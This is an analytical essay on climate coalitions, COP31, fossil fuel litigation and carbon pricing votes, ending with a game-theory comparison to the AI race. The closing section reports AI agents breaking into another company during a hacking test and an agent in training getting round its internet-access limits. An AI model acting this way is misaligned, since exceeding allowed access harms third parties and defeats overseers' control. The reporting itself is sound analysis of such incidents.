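The political scientist Jonas Meckling argued in *Carbon Coalitions* (2011) that emissions trading spread because environmental groups allied with large companies. In the late 1990s, the Environmental Defense Fund helped BP design a trading scheme among its own divisions. BP expected some kind of regulation and preferred a carbon market to a tax. Banks and gas companies could hope to profit from such a market. In 2007, several American environmental groups formed a partnership with companies including General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy to campaign for a national carbon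 market. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create one by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

These coalitions won support by giving away permits. The American bill would have given away about 85 percent of its permits at first, and the EU gave away over 90 percent in the early years of its market. Free permits still discourage pollution, because a company that burns less coal can sell the ones it saves. But a power company also adds the value of the permits it uses to the price of its electricity, because it could have sold them instead. If it uses a million free permits worth 20 euros each, its customers pay an extra 20 million euros. European power companies made large windfall profits this way until 2013, when the EU began making most of them buy their permits.

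Ordinary voters received no such compensation when France raised its carbon tax on fuel. The tax stood at 44.60 euros a tonne in 2018 and was due to reach 55 euros in January 2019, with another increase for diesel. The government used most of the money for its general budget, and it had just abolished most of the country's wealth tax. On 17 November 2018, nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across France. Within three weeks the government had cancelled the planned increase, and the rate has stayed at 44.60 euros.

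Returning the revenue to households may not be enough to win their support. After the protests, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed 3,000 French people about a carbon tax that would return the revenue equally to all adults. They calculated that about 70 percent of people would gain, but only about one in ten accepted the idea, and most expected to lose. Canada paid such rebates and still abolished its consumer carbon charge in 2025.

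The distributive diagnosis explains these results more easily than free-riding does. The French protesters objected to paying while richer people got a tax cut, and few of them demanded that China act first. Green, citing later work by Meckling and colleagues, recommends subsidizing clean industries before imposing costs, so that companies and workers with a stake in those industries already exist when the harder laws come up. She also cites a finding that trade associations opposed to climate policy outspend those for renewable energy by 14 to one.

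### COP31 in Antalya

The UN climate talks can fail even when no country has to pay anything. COP31, with Turkey as president and Australia running the negotiations, was due to end on 20 November 2026. It closed almost 50 hours late, making it the longest COP ever, and did not adopt its main political text, the Antalya Pact. The pact was a *cover decision*, an optional statement of political direction that sits above the technical agreements. Presidencies normally use one to rescue stalled talks, but *El fracaso de Antalya* (Tavera and Parra, 2026) reports that Turkey and Australia announced theirs in October and invited every country to suggest its contents. The text grew to 98 paragraphs and came to include disputes that negotiators could not settle elsewhere.

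The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while accepting that warming would pass it. It also set a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy that consumers use by 2035. Das reports that it called for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. It did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed at COP28 in 2023 to move away from them. The EU, the UK, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule.

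Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) corrects widespread newspaper reports that COP31 produced no agreement. The presidency counted 36 agreed agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News, while Tavera and Parra count only about ten technical decisions and say most postpone the difficult work to 2027. Besides the finance decisions, governments extended a work programme on helping workers through the transition until 2029, set up a task force to improve 59 indicators of progress on adaptation, and adopted guidance on international carbon markets. They failed to extend the programme on cutting emissions. The Centre for Science and Environment, quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), says Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to that draft.

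Carbon Brief's analysis *COP31* (23 November 2026) calls several of the adopted outcomes fairly limited or procedural but finds some progress outside the formal talks. Around 80 countries signed a voluntary version of the electricity target, and more joined groups that are drawing up plans to move away from fossil fuels.

### Two accounts of who was to blame

According to the more common account, oil exporters wrecked the deal. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a group of OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia, along with Russia, blocked any wording on fossil fuels. In MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*, a Reuters report, negotiators from several continents say Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while others struggled to get meetings. Turkey denied favouring anyone. Several negotiators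 also thought the lack of active American engagement had strengthened the Saudi position, since the United States and China had helped broker earlier compromises.

Saudi Arabia had more to lose than usual. *17年来首次！COP31无果而终* (钱, 2026), a report from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, says the regional conflict had badly disrupted Saudi oil exports and that officials expected the economy to shrink by 3.6 percent in 2026.

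Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and pressed at least one developing country in a "threatening tone". One delegate called the demand hypocritical because European countries were buying more gas from Africa. Presidency sources told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. If so, the border charge may have contributed to the pact's failure. The EU said publicly that the text did not mention the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

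The two sides also disagree about how many countries backed each position. Reuters reports that around 130 countries backed a letter demanding that any deal mention the transition, and European Parliament Research says more than 130 refused the final text. Carbon Brief counts at least 32 that rejected it. Chatterjee and Kung reply that blocs with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand for a plan to leave fossil fuels. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so the largest figures on each side can't both be right unless dozens of countries backed the letter while their blocs did not support the EU's demand. Some probably did, since a country can want a deal to mention fossil fuels without wanting a particular plan.

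The accounts of blame are easier to reconcile, because the pact required consensus and either side could have saved it by giving way. The EU hardened its position, and its climate commissioner said on the Saturday that there would be a good deal or none. It also brought no new money, according to Tavera and Parra, so it had little to offer countries that cared more about finance. But the EU was defending wording that every government had accepted in 2023, and by most accounts Saudi Arabia wanted to remove it.

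Free-riding does not explain the Saudi position well, because the sentence would not have required Saudi Arabia to cut anything. For the same reason, the collapse probably did little direct harm to the climate. Governments named fossil fuels in 2023, and fossil emissions still reached a record in 2025.

The failure strengthened calls for majority voting. A majority could have adopted a text that named fossil fuels, though it could not have made Saudi Arabia follow it. Governments failed to settle some agenda items in Antalya, including one on how the convention takes decisions. Under the convention, they can adopt voting rules only by consensus.

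## What campaigns against the fossil fuel industry achieved

Many campaigners lost patience with the UN talks long before the Antalya meeting failed, because oil exporters could always delay the talks. They targeted the fossil fuel industry instead. Since about 2012 they have urged universities to sell oil shares, sued oil companies over the costs of floods and fires, and pressed governments to stop licensing new wells.

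People can join campaigns against the fossil fuel industry without opposing capitalism. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose money came from Standard Oil, announced in 2014 that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, but it kept the rest of its portfolio in the market. Campaigns against private ownership itself are rarer. In 2023 the Democratic Socialists of America helped win a New York law that lets the state's public power company build wind and solar farms, and requires it to do so if private developers fall behind. The company's first plan was for about 3 gigawatts, while the campaigners wanted 15. In Maine that same year, voters rejected a public takeover of the state's two main electricity companies by about 70% to 30%, after the owners spent about $40 million opposing it.

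### Selling the shares

Divestment means selling an industry's shares and bonds for moral or political reasons. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began demanding it around 2011, and the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org took the demand to campuses across the United States a year later. By 2023, about 1,600 institutions with some 40 trillion dollars in assets had committed to some form of divestment. The 40 trillion dollars includes everything the institutions owned, and many divested only from coal, so they sold far less than that.

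When a university sells its Exxon shares, somebody else buys them, and Exxon loses no money. The sale can hurt the company only by raising its *cost of capital*, the return investors demand for providing new money. Suppose a share pays 10 dollars a year and sells for 100. If divestment pushed the price down to 90, a buyer would earn about 11 percent instead of 10. Investors with no objection to oil would buy the shares for that higher return, and the price would mostly recover.

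The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that investors who shun an industry would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to change its cost of capital by more than 1 percent. Truzaar Dordi and Olaf Weber (2019) found that fossil fuel shares fell around the dates of prominent divestment announcements, but Tyler Hansen and Robert Pollin found no significant effect. Even if Dordi and Weber are right, a drop in share price over a few days matters little to a company planning an oil field that will operate for thirty years.

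Loans are a more promising target, since a bank that refuses one withholds new money. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that coal companies whose banks had adopted strict policies against coal borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. Xiaoyan Zhou and colleagues found that the interest margin on loans to coal mines rose by about half between 2007–2010 and 2017–2020, but hardly changed for oil and gas. The whole increase can't be attributed to the campaign, because banks may have noticed that coal was becoming a bad risk.

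McKibben had said from the start that he wanted to damage the industry's reputation more than its finances. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and concluded that the campaign had drawn attention to milder, previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax. Sociologists call this a *radical flank effect*, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. The run-up to the Paris conference fell in the same years and could explain some of the change.

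The divestment campaign succeeded in building a coalition. The World Council of Churches and the British Medical Association joined in 2014, and Ireland's parliament passed a law in 2018 requiring a state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings. The campaign never asked its supporters to endorse abolishing private ownership, which few of them would have done.

### Shell, RWE and TotalEnergies

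In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from the fuel that customers burned. It applied while Shell appealed, yet in March 2024 the company weakened one of its own targets for 2030. The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024 (Taylor Wessing, *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift*, 2024). In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that Shell has a duty to counter dangerous climate change, but held that a civil court cannot set a percentage.

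According to HFW's *Milieudefensie v Shell*, part of the court's reasoning was that Shell could have obeyed the order by no longer reselling fuel it bought from others, and another trader would have sold the same fuel to the same customers. This is a good argument about reselling, where a rival can replace nearly every barrel, but it is weaker for Shell's own oil fields, whose output rivals would only partly replace.

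Milieudefensie filed a second suit in April 2026 to exploit this gap. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*, it demands emissions cuts that can't come from selling assets, and a ban on investing in new oil and gas fields. The first case has reached the Dutch Supreme Court. Clark (2026), in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions*, calls the May hearing the first in which a country's top court would consider a company's responsibility to cut emissions. Milieudefensie expects a ruling in the first half of 2027, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts it in the second or third quarter.

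Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers have filled dangerously full. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company that by Heede's figures had caused 0.47 percent of the world's industrial emissions. He asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the town, about 17,000 euros. In May 2025 a court in Hamm rejected the claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1 percent. But the judges said that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate damage on the other side of the world. Someone whose house is in greater danger could bring a similar claim, though recovering the full cost would mean suing many companies.

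TotalEnergies fared worse than either. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that the company must account for the emissions its customers cause by burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The ruling makes counting emissions by producer part of company law, although accounting for emissions is a lighter duty than cutting them by a fixed amount.

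### Sending the bill in the United States

American cities and states that sue fossil fuel companies mostly want money. Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for the cost of dealing with fires, floods and heat, arguing that the companies had misled the public about the danger of their products. The companies reply that only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state lines. The US Supreme Court had declined to stop a similar suit by Honolulu, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026), but it took up Boulder's case and heard it on 5 October 2026.

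The justices wanted to know whether making companies pay damages is a way of regulating emissions. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) quotes Boulder's lawyer as saying the suit would make the companies "internalize a portion of the costs" of what they do, which is close to Pigou's case for a pollution tax. Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw no difference between such damages and state regulation of emissions worldwide, while Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to those that states brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Both justices have a point. Damages for oil sold in 1990 don't make the next barrel more expensive to produce, but a company that expects to be sued over that barrel too has a reason to raise its price, as it would under a tax.

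Justice Samuel Alito did not take part in the case, so the court could split 4 to 4, which would let Boulder's suit go ahead. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* adds that the justices might decide only that the case reached them too early. A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar suits. The court had not ruled as of 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*), and no jury has heard Boulder's evidence in eight years.

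Vermont and New York tried to avoid long trials by charging companies through legislation. Both passed *climate superfund* acts in 2024, named after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. New York's would have collected 75 billion dollars over 25 years from companies each responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2000 and 2024. The money would have paid for projects such as better drains and stronger power lines. A company with 5 percent of the covered emissions would have owed 150 million dollars a year, whether or not it had deceived anyone.

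Two federal judges have blocked New York's Climate Change Superfund Act. The first ruled on 31 August 2026 in a case brought by 22 Republican state attorneys general and several industry groups, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). The second ruled for the Trump administration on 23 September. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* reports that he gave two reasons. Charging companies for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which states cannot do under the federal Clean Air Act, and charging for what producers do abroad intrudes on foreign policy. New York argued that it was only seeking compensation for past emissions, but Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) reports that this didn't persuade the first judge either. The state appealed both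 rulings on 23 October. Vermont's law is still in force but is being challenged, and legislators in Minnesota, Washington and Connecticut told Mother Jones about their own bills (*Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back*, 2026).

Lawsuits can cost a company money even if it never pays damages. Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics studied 108 climate cases against listed companies and found that the largest fossil fuel and cement producers lost about 0.6 percent of their market value when someone sued them, and 1.5 percent when a court ruled against them. These losses are small compared with the swings oil prices cause, but easier to detect than most effects of divestment.

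### From a treaty proposal to Santa Marta

UN climate agreements long set goals for emissions without mentioning fossil fuels. Since 2020 a network of campaign groups has promoted a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. Countries that joined would stop opening new coal mines and oil and gas fields, wind down existing ones, and help poorer producers replace the lost income. Vanuatu endorsed the proposal in 2022 and Colombia, a large coal exporter, in 2023. About 18 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2025, most of them small island states.

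The COP28 decision of 2023 asked countries to contribute to "transitioning away" from fossil fuels, but it set no date and placed no duty on any individual country. After exporters at COP30 blocked a plan for carrying this out, Colombia and the Netherlands invited willing governments to a separate conference in the Colombian coal port of Santa Marta in April 2026. Delegates came from 57 countries, which together account for about a third of the world's fossil fuel consumption and a fifth of its production (Allan and Jones, 2026, *Summary of the High-Level Segment of the First Conference*). The Dutch government's participant list includes producers such as Norway, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, but not the United States, China, India, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

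The conference did not bind anyone to produce less fossil fuel. Allan and Jones call the outcomes largely procedural: a scientific panel to draw up yearly plans for the transition, a second conference in Tuvalu in 2027, and groups to work on national plans, trade and finance. Panama, Malawi and Ghana called for a fossil fuel treaty, but other governments thought it would take too long or drive producers away. During the meeting, an oil company sued Colombia over its climate policies through *investor–state arbitration*, which lets foreign investors claim compensation from governments. IISD's *What Happened in Santa Marta?* says fossil fuel investors use this system more than anyone else, so a country that closes its oil fields early may have to pay their owners.

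The most original idea was a club of buyers and sellers who would replace their trade in fossil fuels with trade in cleaner goods. In the earlier example, cutting production by 1 million barrels of oil a day lowered world consumption by 0.4 million barrels, and cutting demand by 1 million lowered it by 0.6 million. If the same club did both, the price of oil wouldn't change, so outsiders would have no reason to pump or burn more, and world consumption would fall by the full million. Since the Santa Marta countries consume more than they produce, they could in principle match every cut in production with an equal cut in consumption, without Saudi help.

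It is unclear whether they will, since a coalition of the willing depends on its members staying committed after elections. Mongabay (2026) reports that the Dutch government has increased its fossil fuel subsidies, and that in June Colombians elected a president who had proposed "fracking as much as possible".

### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

The Green New Deal was an attempt to make climate policy popular by attaching it to jobs and public services. In February 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey proposed a resolution for a ten-year mobilisation towards clean energy, with a guaranteed job and health care for every American. Congress never adopted the resolution, which was not a detailed law. In surveys by Abel Gustafson and colleagues, the share of Republicans who supported the plan as described to them fell from 64 percent in December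 2018 to 44 percent in April 2019, as conservative media covered it and more people heard of it.

The Green New Deal had more influence among Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez helped lead the group that wrote Joe Biden's climate platform in 2020, and his administration turned parts of that platform into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The act offered about 370 billion dollars, mainly in tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories, with extra for companies that paid good wages or built in old coal regions. It left out the Green New Deal's job guarantee and health care for all. To win the deciding vote of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, Democrats also included a requirement that the government keep offering land and seabed for oil drilling.

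John Bistline and colleagues (2023) compared nine models and found that the Inflation Reduction Act would bring American emissions in 2030 to 33–40 percent below their 2005 level, against 25–31 percent without it. No lawsuit or divestment campaign has had an effect close to that size. The act paid companies to invest in clean energy, so it owed as much to ordinary industrial policy as to any attack on fossil capital.

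Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that its spending would also create defenders of the law. Most of the investment in new factories went to districts that elected Republicans, and in March 2025 a group of 21 House Republicans asked their party to protect the law's tax credits. Four months later, nearly all of them voted for President Trump's budget law, which passed the House by 218 votes to 214 and ended many of the credits. The credit for buying an electric car expired that September. To qualify for tax credits, new wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027.

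The theory explains the details better. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and carbon capture mostly survived, and a few Republican senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar farms. Households buying electric cars had no organisation to speak for them, and they lost their credits. The distributive diagnosis predicts this pattern, but Republicans may instead have spared the technologies they already liked. Many of the factories were also unfinished, so few workers had jobs there to defend. Princeton's REPEAT Project estimated that the 2025 law would add about 470 million tonnes to American emissions in 2035.

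### Three votes in Washington State

Voters in Washington State have decided on a price for carbon three times, so they offer a rare comparison of coalitions in one place.

| Year | Proposal | Use of the money | Vote for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Carbon tax, starting at $15 a tonne | Lower sales and business taxes, rebates for poorer workers | 41–59 |
| 2018 | Carbon fee, starting at $15 a tonne | Clean energy, forests, hard-hit communities | 43–57 |
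| 2024 | Repeal of the state's carbon market | Would have ended spending on transport and clean energy | 38–62 |

The economist Yoram Bauman designed the 2016 tax to be *revenue-neutral*, meaning that the state would return all the money by cutting other taxes, hoping this would appeal to conservatives. Unions, racial justice groups and several environmental organisations refused to support it because they wanted the money for public investment and thought the campaign had ignored them. Their opposition helped to defeat the tax, but it can't be the only reason it lost, since about 9 percent of voters would have had to switch sides to change the result.

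The same groups wrote the 2018 fee, and this time the left was largely united. Oil companies spent about $31 million against it, including about $13 million from BP, and the fee did only slightly better than the tax. Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor compared the two votes and found that conservatives preferred the design of the tax and liberals that of the fee, so each way of using the money gained some voters and lost others.

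In 2021 the state legislature passed a *cap-and-invest* law, which set up a carbon market and lets the state spend the proceeds. BP supported it. Some racial justice groups opposed it because companies could keep polluting poor neighbourhoods as long as they held permits, but Democrats had enough votes to pass it without their support. The market opened in 2023, and permits sold for over 60 dollars at one auction that year. A hedge fund manager then financed a campaign to repeal the law. Unions, tribes and large companies campaigned to keep it. By the 2024 vote, the market had raised over 2 billion dollars for projects such as buses and electric school buses.

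So voters kept a carbon price well above the 15 dollars they had twice refused. Visible benefits may have persuaded them, and the big oil companies mostly stayed out of the fight. But in all three votes, a majority also chose to leave the law as it was. Unsure voters tend to vote no, which hurt the carbon tax in 2016 and protected the carbon market in 2024. Passing a law through the legislature first, and letting opponents try to repeal it, may matter as much as how the state spends the revenue.

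### Bundling climate policy with social policy

Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2020) tested the main political idea of the Green New Deal in an experiment that showed about 2,500 Americans hypothetical policy packages with randomly varied contents. Adding affordable housing, a 15-dollar minimum wage or a job guarantee made people more likely to support a package. The additions also broadened the coalition by increasing support among people of colour.

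Later research suggests that it matters whether the extra policy helps the people who stand to lose. A minimum wage increase, for example, does little for a miner who already earns three times that wage and is about to lose his job. Alexander Gazmararian (2024) found that Americans in fossil fuel communities were more willing to accept climate policy if it came with help for workers. In surveys of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that support depended on whether people thought a policy would work, whether it was fair to the poor, and whether their own household would lose.

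People answering such surveys haven't seen the other side's advertisements. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the campaigns in Washington reduced support for the two carbon proposals by about 20 percentage points from the level surveys had suggested. A bundle of policies gives opponents more to attack, since someone who likes the wind farms may dislike the job guarantee.

In 2018 Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and 250 million euros of investment over ten years. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared coal towns with similar places elsewhere and found that the Socialists gained almost 2 percentage points in the coal towns in the 2019 election. The deal was cheap because Spanish coal had been shrinking for decades, and little more than a thousand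 miners and subcontractors lost their jobs. A similar deal for the Polish coal town of Bełchatów would have to cover several times as many workers.

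## Whether the AI race has the structure of the climate problem

Before copying any of these campaigns, people who want to slow AI down need to know whether companies race for the same reasons that countries burn coal. Some people attribute the AI race to competition itself, and others attribute it to capitalism.

### Moloch and the race models

Scott Alexander blamed competition in his 2014 account of Moloch. He described a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because cheaper rivals would take his customers. He argued that in any hard enough competition, those who sacrifice some other value to win will prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end everyone has lost that value without gaining on anyone else. Capitalism was only one of his examples, along with arms races between states and rats that breed until their island can't feed them.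 His remedy was an enforceable agreement, much like Hardin's mutual coercion.

In formal models of the AI race, competitors sacrifice safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each company chooses a level of safety, more safety slows it down, and the fastest company wins. A leader that knows its rivals' progress can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic may be an example. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

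Some models come close to assuming their conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma and measures each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses while its rival races always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out what happens to a country that loses control of its own AI.

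### Capitalism as the cause

Ted Chiang said in a 2021 interview that fears about AI are mostly fears about capitalism. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he spoke of anxiety about "how capitalism will use technology". His remark is often quoted in this debate, but it explains what people fear rather than why companies race. He also doubted that AI would ever improve itself explosively, which many people think is what the companies are racing to achieve.

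Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders come closer to naming a cause in their August 2026 essay for Schneier on Security. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and fire four others. They think market incentives decide which happens, and that the same incentives keep American companies training ever more expensive models. They contrast these companies with Chinese developers, who give away smaller models that run on older chips. The contrast is weak evidence about capitalism, because American export controls give Chinese developers a reason to build such models, and some of those developers, such as Alibaba, have shareholders too. Alibaba's head has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and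 colleagues, 2026).

John Ganz combines the two explanations in Unpopular Front. He borrows the term "competitively coerced investment" from James Crotty, an economist who combined the ideas of Marx and Keynes. A company may believe that a new technology is overhyped and that building too much of it will lower profits for the whole industry, but it invests anyway because it fears falling behind more. This is both Alexander's trap and what Marx meant by the coercive laws of competition. Ganz adds that private finance also applies pressure, since bankers would soon object if a boss decided to stop making profits. Publicly funded laboratories would not face that pressure, but they could still fear falling behind.

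### AI and climate compared

| | Climate change | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 states and billions of emitters | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, especially the poor and later generations | Workers and victims of misuse, or everyone if people lose control |
| Harm to those who cause it | A small share of the damage | Possibly the loss of everything they have |
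| Speed | Decades | Months to years |
| How visible a breach is | Fairly visible, from fuel records | Mostly hidden inside companies |
| Substitutes | Wind, solar and batteries for many uses | Smaller models for many uses, but none for winning the race |
| Age of the industry | Over a century | Young, but quickly gaining investors |

The small number of companies should make agreement easier. In Barrett's example, four countries could credibly threaten to punish a cheat, but ten could not. However, one company that keeps racing can do more damage to an AI agreement than one country that keeps burning coal does to a climate treaty. The other countries' cuts still reduce warming, whereas a single uncontrolled AI could cause the whole disaster.

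The most important difference is how badly an AI company could harm itself. If it lost control of a very capable AI, its own losses would be a tiny share of the world's, as with emissions, but they might include the company itself and the lives of the people who run it. Those losses could outweigh everything the company hoped to gain. Other harms from AI are more like pollution. When a company automates away jobs, or a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people.

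AI also moves faster than climate change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The people who hold back may live to benefit, which removes much of the conflict between generations. But they have less time to build trust or to punish one another for cheating.

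A breach of an AI agreement would be hard to detect. Outsiders can photograph a data centre, but they can't tell how much safety work goes on inside. The history of arms control suggests how much detection matters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons that year, then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Amodei wants outside evaluators in each AI company partly because no agreement on pace could be verified without them.

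The AI industry's youth is a temporary advantage. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record, and index funds then had to buy its shares. Many pension savers will therefore own shares that an AI slowdown could make less valuable, just as many already own shares in oil companies.

### When racing alone does not pay

Suppose two companies each choose between caution and racing. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

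| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each. If neither raced, each would get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to race doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

Now suppose that racing alone has a payoff of only 2, because a disaster would also harm the racer. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but caution is the better reply to a cautious one. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which trust may be enough for both companies to hold back. A company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Trust gets harder to sustain with more companies. If five rivals must all hold back and each decides independently, each has to be about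 87 percent likely to do so for the chance that they all do to reach 50 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no country's interest. Racing makes catastrophe more likely, and the winner may not stay dominant, because rivals could steal its model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual caution, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Their figures don't quite support this. The payoff is still 1 for mutual racing and 0 for lone caution, so racing is never worse than caution and is better if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Trusting the rival to be cautious gives a country reason to be cautious too only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. Their better argument is that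 a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

Whether the payoff falls that far depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If winning safely is worth 4, then racing alone is worth 0.85 × 4, or 3.4, minus 15 percent of the racer's loss in a disaster. This falls below 3 if the loss is more than about 2.7, and to 2 if it is about 9.3. At a risk of 1 percent, the loss would have to be more than 96 before racing alone was worth less than 3. So two people who agree about how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about which game the companies are playing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and a company that believes this about its own work has less reason to fear winning.

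A rival's disaster would also hurt the cautious company, which lowers both payoffs in the right-hand column. If a disaster means a loss of 9.3, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, unless the second racer raises the risk of disaster from 15 percent to more than about 23 percent. Above that level, caution is better whatever the rival does.

Roussel and colleagues also allow one country to be ahead. The leader may then prefer to pause while the country behind cuts corners to catch up, but if the two are almost level and fear defeat more than disaster, both race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency for those behind to cut corners. The Roussel paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

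Companies may also face no dilemma. In the game behind the *Falling Behind* experiment, two players who always develop safely end with 59 points each. Two players who always race end with 68 each, unless a disaster wipes out their points. As long as the chance of disaster is below about 13 percent, both do better on average by racing, and neither would want a treaty. Game theorists call this "deadlock". It fits the argument against capitalism better than a prisoner's dilemma does, because the companies gain together and other people bear the harm. Trust between the companies would then achieve nothing, and only workers, voters or governments would have a reason to stop them.

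The blog Nintil replies to Alexander that his traps are much weaker if people are 95 percent selfish rather than completely selfish. That much concern for others wouldn't change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma above, where a company would choose caution only if it valued its rival's payoff more than a third as much as its own. It might be enough if the company also cared a little about each of the billions of people outside the race.

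### Do AI companies wait for their rivals?

Aklin and Mildenberger asked whether governments cut emissions only if others do, and we can ask whether AI companies slow down only if their rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company races whatever its rivals do, while in a stag hunt it slows down if it expects them to. A company that slows down while its rivals race must benefit from caution itself.

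In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI, by contrast, paused without waiting for anyone. In July, a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing other work in which its most capable models used tools. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the August lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down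 behind a safety car, though the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new regulation. By late September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating how AI companies contained their agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. These pauses are therefore good evidence that companies can pause on their own after an accident, but weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent one.

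Amodei's September essay combined both kinds of restraint. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators, which needn't slow it down much, but Amodei made limits on pace depend on coordination, which he hoped would buy time without developers losing their commercial advantage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to "do the same" on the evaluators, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

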